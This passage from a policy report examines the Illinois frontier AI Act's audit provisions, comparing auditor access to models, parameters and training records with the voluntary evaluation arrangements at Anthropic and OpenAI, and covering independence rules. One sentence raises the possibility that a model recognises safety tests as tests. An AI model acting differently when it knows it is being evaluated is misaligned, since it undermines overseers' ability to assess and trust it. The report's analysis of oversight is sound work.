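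The Illinois Act requires developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the requirements for this framework. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised in its plan without having to establish whether the model recognised them as tests.

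Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. That wording leaves open whether auditors can demand the model's parameters and activations. A company could argue that its records are enough to check compliance, and an auditor could reply that judging whether a risk assessment was adequate requires examining the model.

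| | Running the model | Parameters and activations | Training data and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Through internal systems, details not specified | Not specified, and the architecture is off limits | Internal systems, but no customer data or legally privileged information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Material for one chapter of a risk report |
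| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Auditors under the Illinois Act | Not specified | Not specified | Whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published material |

The Act has stricter rules on independence than the voluntary arrangements do. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.
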